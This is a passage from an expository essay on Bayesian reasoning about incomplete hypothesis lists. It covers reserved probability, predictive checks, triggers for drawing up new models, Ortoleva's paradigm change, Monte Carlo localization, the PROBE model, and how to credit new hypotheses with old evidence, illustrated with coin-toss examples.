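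A p-value is also easy to mistake for the strength of the evidence. The 1 in 155 is the probability of 14 *or more* heads under B. The broad average gives that range a probability of one third, about 51 times as high. But the actual result was exactly 14 heads, which is only 9.8 times as probable under the broad average as under B.

With many tosses, the two routes can disagree about whether the evidence counts for or against B. Suppose 10,000 tosses give 4,100 heads, where B predicts 4,000. The p-value is about 2%, so B fails a check at 5%. Yet the result is about ten times as probable under B as under the broad average, so the reserved probability falls. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. It arises because the check measures only how unusual the result is under B, while the ratio compares B with the average, and the result is even less probable under most of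 the biases in that average.

A check can be more or less sensitive than a named rival, depending on what the designer anticipated. After 20 tosses of the HTHTT machine, the switch count gives a p-value below 1%, while the probability of a state that tracks the previous toss has risen from 5% to 48%. Checks have the advantage that an analyst can easily add one after noticing something odd, provided that fresh data then confirm the finding.

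With enough data, both routes detect errors too small to matter. If the true heads probability is 0.41, B's prediction is off by only one head in a hundred tosses, but over 100,000 tosses the expected number of heads is more than six standard deviations from B's prediction. Gelman and colleagues advise choosing statistics that reflect the purpose of the analysis. They found that some models that fitted a sample's total badly gave poor estimates of the population's total but could give excellent estimates of its median.

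Checks are clearly more useful than a reserved probability for repairing a model, because a failed check at least shows which feature the model got wrong, while a reserved probability of 97% doesn't indicate which assumption is at fault. Gelman and his co-workers modelled how income affects voting in the 50 US states, at first assuming the same effect everywhere. Plots of the misfit by state led them to let the effect vary, and they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in Mississippi than in Connecticut. With the predictively oriented method, the analyst can also use the blended predictions straight away, although Liu and colleagues leave finding the faulty part of the model to future work. Even a specific failure has many possible explanations. For example, too many switches between heads and tails could come from a machine that repeats HTHTT, one that usually alternates,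 or a person trying to make the tosses look random.

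## When to draw up a new list

A reserved probability of 97%, or a failed check, is a reason to suspect the list. Whether to look for a new one also depends on how much is at stake, because thinking up hypotheses takes time and may produce nothing. The search may be worth the effort at a reserved probability of only 3% if a great deal depends on the answer, and may not be worth it even at 97% if little does.

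### Weighing the search against its cost

A simple illustrative rule treats regeneration as a purchase. Let $R$ be the current reserved probability, $s$ the chance that a search finds a better model if the list is wrong, $V$ the value of having that model, and $C$ the cost of the search. The reasoner should regenerate when

$$R\,s\,V>C .$$

Suppose a gambler bets one dollar at even money on every toss of the coin. She follows model B, which gives heads a probability of 0.4, so she bets on tails. The true probability of heads is 0.7, so she loses 40 cents a toss on average. With a better model, she would bet on heads and win 40 cents a toss on average. Over the 100 tosses still to come, switching to that model would improve her expected result by 80 dollars. If a search for a better model costs 10 dollars and succeeds half the time, it is worthwhile when $R$ exceeds $10/(0.5\times80)$, or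 25%.

The reserved probability starts at 5% and reaches 18% after 7 heads in 10 tosses. A search would then bring in about 7 dollars on average, less than it costs. After 14 heads in 20 tosses, the reserved probability is 51% and a search is worth about 20 dollars, so she should start looking. No reserved probability would be high enough to justify a search if she had only 10 tosses left to bet on. With 1,000 left, the break-even point is 2.5%, which is below her initial 5%, so she should have searched before the first toss.

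The gambler can't know that a better model is worth 80 dollars, because its value depends on the true bias. She could estimate that value from the none-of-the-above state's predictions, which would give about 73 dollars after 14 heads in 20 tosses. The value of $s$ is harder to estimate, and a record of past searches is probably the best guide.

A failed search is also evidence that the list is right. If searches succeed half the time when the list is wrong and never when it is right, one failure lowers the reserve from 51% to 34%, and a second lowers it to 21%. The gambler should therefore try again after the first failure and stop after the second. Even this calculation overstates the value of searching again, because the easy ideas usually come first and $s$ falls with each attempt.

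The rule compares searching now with never searching, so it ignores the option of waiting. At a reserve of 30%, a search has an expected profit of 2 dollars. Waiting ten more tosses would delay the better model, at an average cost of 1.20 dollars. But the list has a 70% chance of being right, and if it is, ten tosses will often bring the reserve back below 25% and save the 10 dollars a search costs. Waiting is the better choice here, so the real threshold is somewhat above 25%.

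The break-even point rises further if drawing up a new list means discarding the old one. Let $L$ be the loss from discarding a list that was right. The condition becomes $R\,s\,V>C+(1-R)L$. If $L$ is 20 dollars, the break-even point rises from 25% to 50%. Enlarging the list instead of replacing it avoids most of this loss.

### Raising the alarm before a rival exists

The rule needs a value for $R$, which depends on how well some alternative predicts the data. Laskey (2013), in *Conflict and Surprise*, a paper from a 1991 conference, points out that this is circular. People use a small model to avoid the work of building a fuller one, but they would have to build the fuller one to find out whether the small one has failed.

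*A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013) therefore argues that a likelihood ratio can judge candidate revisions once they exist, but that the system needs a measure of conflict that is easier to compute to decide when to start building them. The paper adds that Laskey, Cohen and Martin had proposed such a measure without saying how high it must be before building should start. In principle, the cost-benefit rule sets that threshold, if someone can put numbers on its terms.

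Laskey's cheap measures come from "straw models", alternatives that nobody believes but that are easy to compute. The broad average over coin biases is one. Another, which Jensen and colleagues had used, treats all the pieces of evidence $x_1,\dots,x_k$ as unrelated and compares that assumption with the model in use:

$$c=\log_2\frac{P(x_1)\cdots P(x_k)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_k)} .$$

Suppose a diagnosis program assigns each of two symptoms a probability of 0.1, but assigns the two together a probability of only 0.001, because different diseases cause them. For a patient with both, the ratio is (0.1 × 0.1) / 0.001 = 10, and $c$ is 3.3. The patient may have a disease that isn't in the program.

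The ratio inside the logarithm is an e-value for the program's model, so if that model is right, the ratio reaches 10 in at most a tenth of cases. In this example, it does so in one case in a thousand. But small positive values of $c$ mean little. Laskey constructed a correct model under which $c$ is above zero 55% of the time.

### Dropping a prior after unlikely news

Pietro Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2010) uses only the probability of the news under the current theory, without a straw model. It describes an investor who relies on one economic model until a financial crisis arrives. Under that model, a crisis was possible but very unlikely. Instead of just updating, the investor wonders whether it was the wrong model to begin with.

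The agent in Ortoleva's theory has a set of priors, a second-order prior $\rho$ that ranks them, and a threshold $\varepsilon$. At first she uses only the prior $\pi$ that $\rho$ ranks highest. When she learns $A$, she updates $\pi$ by Bayes' rule if $\pi(A)>\varepsilon$. If $\pi(A)\le\varepsilon$, she returns to the whole set and picks

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\rho(\pi)\,\pi(A),$$

which she then updates on $A$.

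In the coin example, $\rho$ gives 0.6 to B, 0.3 to A and 0.1 to a coin with a heads probability of 0.7, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The agent starts with B and then learns how many of 20 tosses landed heads.

| Heads in 20 | Probability under B | Updated weight of the 0.7 coin | Model she uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.5% | 35% | B |
| 13 | 1.5% | 65% | B |
| 14 | 0.5% | 87% | The 0.7 coin |

In the middle row, a Bayesian who averaged over all three models would already favour the 0.7 coin. Ortoleva's agent stays with B because 13 heads did not surprise her enough to make her consider the other models.

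Whether she reconsiders also depends on how the news arrives. If she learns the exact order of the tosses, any sequence of ten has a probability below 1% under B, so she will reconsider whatever happens. Laskey had described this difficulty with improbable evidence in general, and cited Habbema's remedy, which is to define a set of surprising outcomes in advance and keep its total probability small. In Ortoleva's model an unnecessary alarm does little damage, since the agent goes back to $\rho$ and picks B again if B is still ahead. Failing to reconsider when she should is worse. If she tests each toss separately, every result has a probability of at least 40%, so no run of heads will make her reconsider. The formal model covers only a single arrival of news, so it doesn't determine which test to use.

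With $\varepsilon=0$, the agent follows Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and she can also respond to events she gave zero probability, where the rule is undefined. Ortoleva derives the whole procedure from conditions on her choices. The new condition, Dynamic Coherence, rules out a circle in which learning one thing makes her certain of a second, learning the second makes her certain of a third, and so on back to the first, but her beliefs depend on which of them she learns.

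Ortoleva's main explanation for why an agent would ignore models she considers possible is that estimating a model costs money and effort, so it makes sense to work with the likeliest until something goes wrong. But every prior she can adopt was in $\rho$ from the start. If $\rho$ had not included the 0.7 coin, she would reconsider the set after 14 heads and choose B again. The theory describes how a shock revives a neglected hypothesis, as Jaynes's fire extinguisher does, but not how someone invents a new one.

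### A robot that loses its place

Some robots add guesses that were not on their list. A program called Monte Carlo localization works out where a robot is on a known map. It keeps many guesses, or particles, each with a position and a heading. After every sensor reading, it weights each particle by the likelihood of that reading, then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. Soon nearly all of them are in one place. If somebody then picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere, no particle is near its new position, and reweighting can't put one there.

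Thrun, Burgard and Fox (2006), in *Probabilistic Robotics*, describe an augmented version that watches for a fall in the average weight $w_{\text{avg}}$ of the particles. It keeps two running averages, one slow and one fast:

$$w_{\text{slow}}\leftarrow w_{\text{slow}}+\alpha_{\text{slow}}(w_{\text{avg}}-w_{\text{slow}}),\qquad w_{\text{fast}}\leftarrow w_{\text{fast}}+\alpha_{\text{fast}}(w_{\text{avg}}-w_{\text{fast}}),$$

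with $\alpha_{\text{slow}}$ much smaller than $\alpha_{\text{fast}}$. Each time the program draws a particle, it draws a random position instead with probability

$$\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{w_{\text{fast}}}{w_{\text{slow}}}\right\}.$$

The comparison with the robot's own past determines what counts as a low likelihood. Suppose the rates are 0.1 and 0.001, and the average weight drops to a fifth of its usual value when someone moves the robot. The program then draws 8% of its particles at random after one reading, 32% after five, and 52% after ten. If the first bad reading was only a glitch, the other 92% of the particles are still where they should be.

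Thrun and his co-authors illustrate this with a legged robot on a small football field marked by six coloured posts. A referee lifts the robot and sets it down somewhere else. The first post it sees afterwards doesn't trigger new particles, because the fast average is still high. After several more sightings, the program adds particles placed to fit the latest sighting instead of scattered at random, and the robot recovers its position. In data from a robot in a crowded museum, the program with random particles lost the robot's position less often than the plain one. A third version, which always generates a small share of its particles from the latest reading, typically around 5%, did better still. It doesn't need a rule for when to start adding them.

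A low likelihood can have other causes, such as noisy sensors or particles that are still spread out early in the search. Averaging protects against brief noise but not against a poor fit that lasts, because the slow average gradually drops to the new level. If someone has moved all the furniture and no position on the map fits the readings, the random share climbs to about 79% and then falls to 17% after 3,000 readings. A fit that was poor from the beginning never triggers the alarm, so Model B would not trigger it on a coin that had always landed heads 70% of the time.

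The robot's task is also easier than most, since its designers know every position it could be in and a random guess will eventually land near the right one. Even so, whoever sets up the robot has to switch the feature on. Nav2's *AMCL*, the manual page for an open-source navigation program, lists both rates as zero by default, which leaves the averages fixed. It suggests 0.1 and 0.001 as good values.

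### How people decide to try something new

In *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, Collins and Koechlin (2012) built PROBE, a model of human choice with an explicit none-of-the-above state. PROBE tracks a few strategies at once and calculates the reliability of each, meaning the probability that the strategy suits the current situation. It also tracks "random behaviour", a noise model that represents the possibility that no known strategy fits.

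If one strategy has a reliability above 0.5, PROBE acts on it. Otherwise, it creates and acts on a new strategy by blending old ones from long-term memory and adding some noise. The new strategy is provisional because its reliability starts at one third or less. PROBE keeps it if its reliability passes 0.5 before that of any older strategy, and discards it if an older strategy passes 0.5 first.

This trigger responds both to doubt about which stored strategy is right and to doubt about whether any of them is. Suppose three strategies have reliabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15, and the none-of-the-above state has 0.10. PROBE creates a new strategy, though it is 90% likely that one of the old ones is right. A rival model called MAX creates one only when random behaviour is more reliable than every stored strategy, so it would keep using the first. The cost-benefit rule would do the same unless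 very little would be lost in a trial, as in a laboratory task, where a wrong key press loses one small reward.

In the first experiment, 22 people saw one of three digits on each trial and pressed one of four keys. The right key earned a reward 90% of the time and any other key 10% of the time. After 36 to 54 trials, without warning, the right key for every digit changed. In one session nearly every change brought a new set of pairings between digits and keys, while in the other the same three sets recurred.

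People chose correctly about 2% of the time right after a change and about 90% of the time some 30 trials later. By the third or fourth trial, around 40% of presses were on keys that were wrong both before and after the change, which suggests that people quickly gave up the old strategy and explored. They recovered faster in the session where sets of pairings recurred. In that session, a reward for one digit also made a correct answer to a different digit more likely on the next trial, so people were recalling whole sets of pairings rather than relearning them one by one.

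Collins and Koechlin fitted PROBE to each person's choices, along with three rivals: a simple learner with only one strategy, a model that recycles a fixed number of strategies, and MAX. PROBE fitted best on every measure, including one that penalises extra parameters, and only PROBE reproduced the difference between the two sessions. It fitted best when it tracked about three strategies. With its settings tuned to the task, PROBE would have answered 80% of trials correctly, compared with 77% for the participants. A second experiment, in which 49 people could also use the colour of the digits as a clue, gave the same ranking.

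These fits show that PROBE describes the choices better than three alternatives, two of which are PROBE with a component removed. They don't show that the brain calculates a reserved probability. The evidence for a limit of about three strategies is stronger. When 30 more people faced four recurring sets, the best-fitting model still tracked between three and four strategies, and the participants performed as if every set were new. *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* suggests that such a limit exists because monitoring every stored strategy would take too much computation.

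### One challenger at a time

An agent that never stops searching for new models doesn't need an alarm to trigger the search. Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, describes a forecaster who can't compute all the models she might consider, so she handles only two at a time, the current model and one challenger. At each step she multiplies the prior by the likelihood for both, keeps the model with the higher product, and draws another challenger.

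If the search mostly proposes models similar to the current one, the forecaster makes small refinements for long periods. Occasionally, a very different model explains the accumulated anomalies and replaces the current one. Laskey notes that this resembles Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which long stretches of routine work alternate with sudden changes of paradigm.

Laskey proves that if one of the models is correct and the search keeps returning to every model indefinitely, however rarely, the forecasts converge on those of the correct model. If none is correct, the forecaster settles on the model with the best long-run logarithmic score, as she would with ordinary updating.

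A practical flaw of the procedure is that she must remember the entire record to score each challenger. In Laskey's second version, she compares the two models only on the next $k$ observations and then forgets those observations. This version never settles, because a challenger can always displace a good model by luck. The table shows the effect of $k$ for the coin, with B as the current model, the 0.7 coin as the challenger, and equal priors. The last column assumes that only one challenger in ten is the 0.7 coin and that the other nine never displace B.

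| Tosses per trial | Chance of dropping B when B is true | Chance of dropping B when the 0.7 coin is true | Average number of tosses before a wrong B goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 84% | 60 |
| 20 | 5.7% | 89% | 226 |
| 50 | 1.6% | 99% | 506 |

A forecaster who uses short trials discards a true model about one time in three, while one who uses long trials keeps a false model for hundreds of tosses. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and lengthening them, so that the forecaster gives up a model quickly at first, when it is likely to be poor, and less readily later.

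### Switching too often and switching too late

Every trigger trades off the risk of dropping a good list after ordinary bad luck against the risk of keeping a wrong list for too long. The four procedures lead to these errors in different circumstances.

| Procedure | What sets off a change | Changes needlessly when | Fails to change when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortoleva's agent | The prior in use gave the news a probability of $\varepsilon$ or less | Bad luck makes the news improbable and puts another prior ahead | News comes in small pieces, or no conceivable prior is right |
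| Augmented localization | Recent likelihood falls below its long-run average | The sensors are noisy for a while | The fit was always poor |
| PROBE | No strategy has a reliability above 0.5 | Several familiar strategies look equally good | A wrong strategy still predicts much better than chance |
| Laskey's forecaster with short memory | A challenger does better over one trial | Trials are short | The search rarely proposes a good challenger |

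The reserved probability has an advantage over all four because the false-alarm bound limits how often a correct list can trigger it. A fixed error threshold, such as the one in the Model Discovery Agent, has no such guarantee unless someone calibrates it.

One way to reduce thrashing is to switch models only when the Bayes factor in favour of a competitor exceeds a threshold greater than 1, a rule studied in Ba (2021), *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*. This works well with one competitor, but if the number of competitors is unlimited, even the true model may eventually be dropped, because some competitor will always happen to fit the noise. The threshold therefore has to be high relative to the number of competitors. By Ville's inequality, an agent considering ten fixed competitors can keep the total risk of dropping the true model at or below 5% with a threshold of 200.

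PROBE's probation period instead allows an early trial and delays the commitment, which suits problems where trying something does little harm and forgetting what one knew does a lot. People seem to differ in how they use it. About a third of the participants in the two experiments could not recall the recurring sets afterwards. In the fitted model, they differed clearly from the rest only in giving new strategies a higher starting reliability, and so accepted them sooner. In the second experiment, they adapted faster than the others when the pairings were new and more slowly when an old set returned.

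### When the agent's own actions hide the evidence

In the cases so far, the data didn't depend on what the reasoner did. Often they do, and a wrong model can then lead the reasoner to choose actions that don't reveal its errors. Ba gives the example of an investor who is far too pessimistic about the stock market. She keeps her money in a safe alternative, which pays what she expected. Extreme pessimism is more likely to last than extreme optimism, because an investor who is far too optimistic buys stocks, sees the returns, and gradually learns the truth.

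Neither of the earlier methods would help the pessimist. Her list and the none-of-the-above state give the same probability to the return on the safe alternative, so the ratio between them stays at 1 and her 5% reserve never changes. Her model also passes every predictive check on the data she has. The example assumes that she can't learn the returns without investing, which fits a stake in a private business better than a share with a published price.

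Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, generalise the point with a model of a large population. Each generation fits its model of the world to the results of the previous generation's actions and then acts on the best fit. Models that lead to higher payoffs spread. Fudenberg and Lanzani ask whether the old behaviour returns after a small group starts to consider a wider range of possibilities. The old behaviour can always return if the old model correctly predicts the results of the actions people take, however wrong it is about the actions they avoid. The wider model then fits no better, so the small group has no reason to act differently.

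People can keep using a wrong model even when its errors show in the data. In one example, people choose an effort level of 3, 4 or 5 and pay tax on what they earn. The tax takes a sixth of income up to about 5.3 and eleven twelfths of anything above that. The three levels yield average payoffs of about 2.50, 2.80 and 2.60 after tax and the cost of effort, so 4 is best. But people who assume a single flat rate estimate it at 21% and choose 5.

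Now a few of them use a model in which the tax rate rises smoothly with income, and it fits the data better. But their data come from people working at level 5, whose incomes are close to the point where the rate jumps, so they conclude that the rate climbs steeply everywhere and cut their effort to 3. They end up worse off than those who kept the flat-rate model, and that model survives. In the cost-benefit rule, $V$ was negative, because a model that fits the available data better can still be a worse guide to actions that nobody has tried.

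Small differences in past behaviour can determine whether widening a model leads to a better or worse decision. Fudenberg and Lanzani also describe a seller who charges either 2 or 10 and underestimates both how many customers there are and how strongly they react to price. The low price is much better, with an average revenue of 68 against 20, but the two look equally good under the best-fitting model she considers. If she has charged the low price 35 times out of 36, the main thing her model can't explain is the high demand. Widening the model slightly then leads her to raise her estimate of demand and mistakenly switch to the high price. If she has charged the high price a little more often, her data mainly show how customers react to price, and the same widening leads her to choose the low price.

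People can escape such a trap in two ways. Those with the wider model may do better, so their approach spreads. Or they may do no better, but their unusual actions produce results that show everyone else what the old model got wrong. Deliberate experiments also produce such results, and would help the pessimistic investor too. If she bought a small stake in the market, even though she expected to lose it, she would get the data that she never gets by following her model.

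## Bringing new hypotheses in without rewarding hindsight

Suppose the gambler pays for a search after seeing 14 heads in 20 tosses, and a friend proposes model C, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. She can't adopt C using Bayes' rule alone, because a model missing from her list has a prior of zero. The probabilities of A, B and the none-of-the-above state already add up to one, so any probability she gives C has to come from one of them.

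She also has to decide whether the 20 old tosses count in C's favour. C predicts them well, but her friend chose 0.7 after seeing that 70% of them were heads.

### Dividing the catch-all

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism, the reasoner makes room for a new hypothesis by splitting the catch-all into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off". If the catch-all had a prior of $\tau$ and the new hypothesis gets $p$, the smaller catch-all keeps $\tau-p$. The reasoner backdates the new prior to before the first observation and then applies Bayes' rule to all the old data.

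The gambler had reserved a probability of 0.05 for none of the above. She moves 0.02 from it to C and leaves the other 0.03 there, still spread evenly over every possible bias.

| Hypothesis | Backdated prior | Probability of the 20 tosses | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (heads 0.2) | 0.475 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0001 |
| B (heads 0.4) | 0.475 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.30 |
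| C (heads 0.7) | 0.02 | 4.94 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.51 |
| None of the above | 0.03 | 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.19 |

B is still about 2,900 times as probable as A, because the split doesn't change the ratios among the old hypotheses. But the gambler's probability of heads on the next toss has risen from 54% to 61%, although she hasn't tossed the coin again. Ordinary updating changes a probability only in response to new evidence. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, accept that a reasoner who moves to a larger list of hypotheses loses the guarantee that her probabilities fit together over time.

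The table also shows that she did more than split the reserve. The whole reserve had a prior times likelihood of 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ before the split, and C alone has 9.9 × 10⁻⁸. A part can't be more probable than the whole, so by giving C a prior of 0.02 she has in effect admitted that an even spread over all biases understated her belief in biases near 0.7. A strict division would have capped C's prior at about 0.012. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this conflict only because their catch-all has no numerical likelihood.

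### Three versions

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe three versions of their proposal. In the vocal version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood are unspecified symbols that appear in every posterior. The silent version omits the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on the current list of hypotheses. The hybrid version, which they prefer, works like the silent one except when a new hypothesis arrives and needs a prior, which is the only time it includes the catch-all.

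In the silent version, the reasoner can give a new hypothesis any posterior she likes. Requiring her to backdate a prior doesn't restrict her because, as Sterkenburg and de Heide point out, she can find a prior that produces whatever posterior she wants. If the gambler compares only A, B and C and wants C to have a posterior of 90%, she can give it a prior of 0.10. The hybrid version limits her if the catch-all's prior is a definite number, since she can't give new hypotheses more prior probability than the catch-all has.

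Earman worried that each wave of new theories would then get a smaller prior, until a new theory had no real chance. The priors do shrink, but a modest amount of extra data can make up for it. If every newcomer takes two fifths of what is left of the 0.05, the tenth gets 0.0002, a hundredth of C's prior. If 70% of tosses land heads, a tenth model that predicts as well as C would need only about 25 extra tosses to offset its smaller prior in the comparison with B.

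### Why old evidence should sometimes count

Backdating lets a theory gain support from facts already known before it existed. Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that such support is a problem for Bayesians. Once a reasoner has learned a fact, the fact has probability 1, so updating on it again changes nothing. Yet physicists count the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for general relativity, although astronomers had measured it decades before the theory existed.

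Wenmackers and Romeijn answer that the list of hypotheses has changed, so the old evidence can be used again to assess the hypotheses on it. Their food inspector thinks of contaminated test strips only after her five positive tests. If she gives this explanation the same prior as a careless kitchen, those five results make it 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, without her testing another dish.

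### Do the old ratios have to stay the same?

Economists have derived the same rule for old hypotheses from assumptions about how people choose. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) builds the possible states of the world from the actions a person can take and the consequences each might have. Two actions and two consequences make four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. The main assumption is that the discovery doesn't change how the person ranks options that differ only in the old states. The paper also assumes the usual axioms of expected utility and that her attitude to risk stays the same. Together, these assumptions imply that any probability given to the new states is taken proportionally from the old ones, so the ratios between the old states' probabilities don't change.

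The rule also covers states the person knew about but thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but didn't know that the bowls could lead to the fever.

The theorem doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get. Karni and Vierø (2016) later added beliefs about the chance of discovering consequences that nobody can yet describe, which is the closest thing in their theory to a reserved probability.

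Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that a new idea can rightly change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You had already considered that the two might just be warm friends, and this now becomes more likely relative to an affair. Steele and Stefánsson reject splitting this into two steps, where a new possibility leaves the ratios alone and a piece of evidence then changes them, because the second step would be an unexplained change of mind.

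Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives an example in which you think Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and you reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of a quarter, which makes Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative.

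He also retells a case from Anna Mahtani in which you hear singing in the shower of a shared flat and think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or your friend Bob, a tenant. You then realize that there may be another tenant. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same probability before, so keeping their ratio would force you to give zero probability to the other tenant singing.

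The rule's defenders have replied by examining what changes when someone has a new idea. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates revising the set of possibilities from assigning probabilities to it, and argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first step before we can state a rule for the second. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle new ideas without amendment. On this view, someone who has heard only of novels and poetry and then learns about short stories splits a "something else" that was already among her possibilities.

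Most of the rule still holds for the coin despite these objections. Steele and Stefánsson allow that it may hold for mutually exclusive theories, such as A, B and C. Each of the three gives a fixed probability to every sequence, so adding C can't change how well A or B fits the data. Mahtani's case does give a reason not to apply the rule to broader claims, such as "the coin favours tails", which includes A, B and part of the reserve. The idea behind C might also change the priors. If the friend suggests that somebody bent the coin, and slight bends are easier to make than severe ones, then B should become more probable relative to A.

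Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that a little doubt about one's prior can also change the ratios. Suppose a person is 90% confident in one prior and 10% in another, and acts on whichever has the most support, as in Ortoleva's theory. A new idea then splits the first prior into ten more detailed versions with 9% each, while the second has only one version and keeps its 10%. She switches to the second, and her old ratios change. This happens only because she picks a single version, and averaging over all of them would keep the ratios the same.

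### A hypothesis written after the fact

The friend's second proposal is that the coin was bound to produce these 20 tosses in exactly this order, and that the next toss will be tails. This hypothesis gives the old data a probability of 1. The gambler thinks it is silly and gives it a prior of only 0.0001, taken from the reserve. Its prior times likelihood is then 0.0001, while the total for everything else on her list is 0.0000002, so its posterior is 99.8% and she is now almost certain of tails.

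To keep the exact-sequence hypothesis below 1%, she would have needed a prior of about 2 in a billion. Nobody can judge the probability of a silly idea that precisely, so it is dangerous to give a new hypothesis full credit for fitting old data. If the next toss is heads, that rules out the hypothesis, but the friend can write another that fits all 21 tosses.

### How endless newcomers prevent convergence

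An ordinary Bayesian whose list includes the true model will, with probability 1, end up giving the right probability for the next observation. Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether an open-minded Bayesian still does so once somebody has proposed the true model. She does if only a finite number of further hypotheses arrive, because her list eventually stops changing, but she may not if they never stop arriving.

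The failure is easy to produce in the silent version, since nothing stops her from giving every new hypothesis a large posterior. Sterkenburg and de Heide built an example in which the hybrid version fails too, even though all the new hypotheses have to share one reserve.

Suppose the only model on the list is the true one, a fair coin, and the reserve is 0.05. The first new model gets half the reserve, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so the reserve never runs out. Each new model assigns probability 1 to the tosses so far, 90% to tails on the next toss, and 50% to tails on every toss after that.

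The fair coin gives each observed toss a probability of one half. Each toss before the next newcomer arrives therefore doubles that newcomer's advantage, while its prior is only half the previous newcomer's. With waits of 8, 9, 10 tosses and so on, the first newcomer arrives with 87% of the probability and each later one with over 99%. The reasoner then puts the chance of tails at about 85% the first time and almost 90% after that, although the coin is fair. This keeps happening however the tosses fall, so her forecasts never settle at 50%.

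The fair coin has a prior of at least 0.95 in every backdated calculation, which might seem enough to guarantee convergence. But those calculations include hypotheses that did not exist when she made her earlier forecasts. Sterkenburg and de Heide therefore multiply together the forecasts she actually made:

$$P^{\infty}(y_1,\dots,y_t)=\prod_{s=1}^{t}P_{s-1}(y_s),$$

where $P_{s-1}$ is her forecast from the list as it stood just before observation $s$. Convergence would follow if this product always stayed above some fixed fraction of the probability that the true model gives to the same data. Here no fixed fraction works. Every time a newcomer predicts tails and the coin lands heads, the product falls by 70% to 80% relative to the truth.

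### The forward-looking repair

Sterkenburg and de Heide keep the limited reserve and change how a newcomer's likelihood is worked out. For data that arrived before the newcomer $H$, they set

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_t\mid H)=P^{\infty}(y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

The new hypothesis gets the same score on the old data as the reasoner's own forecasts did, so those data count neither for nor against it, and only its later predictions can distinguish it from her forecasts. The idea comes from research on combining forecasts from experts who sometimes abstain. In each round, the method treats absent experts as if they had agreed with the combined forecast.

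In their scheme, the catch-all makes no predictions, so the forecasts come from the listed models alone. C starts with its prior share of the enlarged list, 0.02/0.97 = 2.1%, instead of the 51% from the backdated calculation. The exact-sequence hypothesis starts at about 0.01%.

The proof shows that if the reserve starts at $\tau$, the product of the reasoner's forecasts is always at least $1-\tau$ times what it would have been without any new hypotheses. With a reserve of 0.05, an endless stream of bad hypotheses can therefore add at most about 0.05 nats to her total log loss, which is less than B loses against the truth in a single toss. Once somebody proposes the true model, her forecasts of the next observation converge to the right probabilities with probability 1.

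Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture, without proof, that the same holds for forecasts of the distant future. They also leave open when a reasoner should accept new hypotheses.

### What the repair costs

The repair excludes the old tosses for both C and the exact-sequence hypothesis, although they are much better evidence for C. B starts with 97.9% of the probability on the list, and C needs about 21 more tosses at 70% heads to catch up, which is roughly as much evidence as the gambler already had. She would keep betting on tails for about 17 of those tosses and end up about 14 dollars worse off on average than if she had switched at once.

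A none-of-the-above state that makes its own predictions creates a different problem. The simplest way to add C without credit for past tosses is to give it 2 percentage points of the reserve's current 51%, leaving B at 49%. The gambler's forecasts barely suffer, because the broad average already gives heads a 68% chance. But the average keeps its credit for the first 20 tosses, while C has none. After 20 more tosses with 14 heads, C has only 5% and the reserve has 92%. With full credit, C would have had 78%. If 70% of tosses kept landing heads, C would overtake the reserve only after more than 12,000 tosses. Meanwhile, the high reserve would lead the gambler to pay for another search, although the last one found the right answer.

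If old evidence were ignored, the food inspector would have to order five more dishes to regain the evidence she had when she thought of the contaminated strips. General relativity would have gained no support from Mercury's orbit, even though Einstein had no adjustable number to fit to it. Ignoring old evidence is much easier to justify when the proposer could have fitted almost any data.

### Charging for length, or waiting for new data

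A prior that halves with each extra bit of description, like the universal predictor's, makes this distinction. A list of 20 tosses takes 20 bits. If the gambler sets aside 0.02 for hypotheses that list the tosses, each of the million or so possible lists gets about 2 in 100 million. The list that matches the data ends up with a posterior probability of 14% instead of more than 99%. It has the same weight as a noise model with a prior of 0.02, because the tosses rule out every other list.

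C also needs a correction, though a smaller one, because the friend would have proposed 0.6 or 0.8 if the tosses had gone differently. Suppose the gambler divides the 0.02 equally among the seven biases with one decimal place that were not already on her list, and leaves the other six shares in the reserve. C's prior is then 0.003 and its posterior is 11%, so its original posterior of 51% included some reward for hindsight.

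| How the newcomer enters | C | Exactly this sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit, with priors of 0.02 and 0.0001 | 51% | Over 99% |
| Full credit, with 0.02 divided among similar hypotheses | 11% | 14% |
| No credit for the old tosses | About 2% | About 0.01% |

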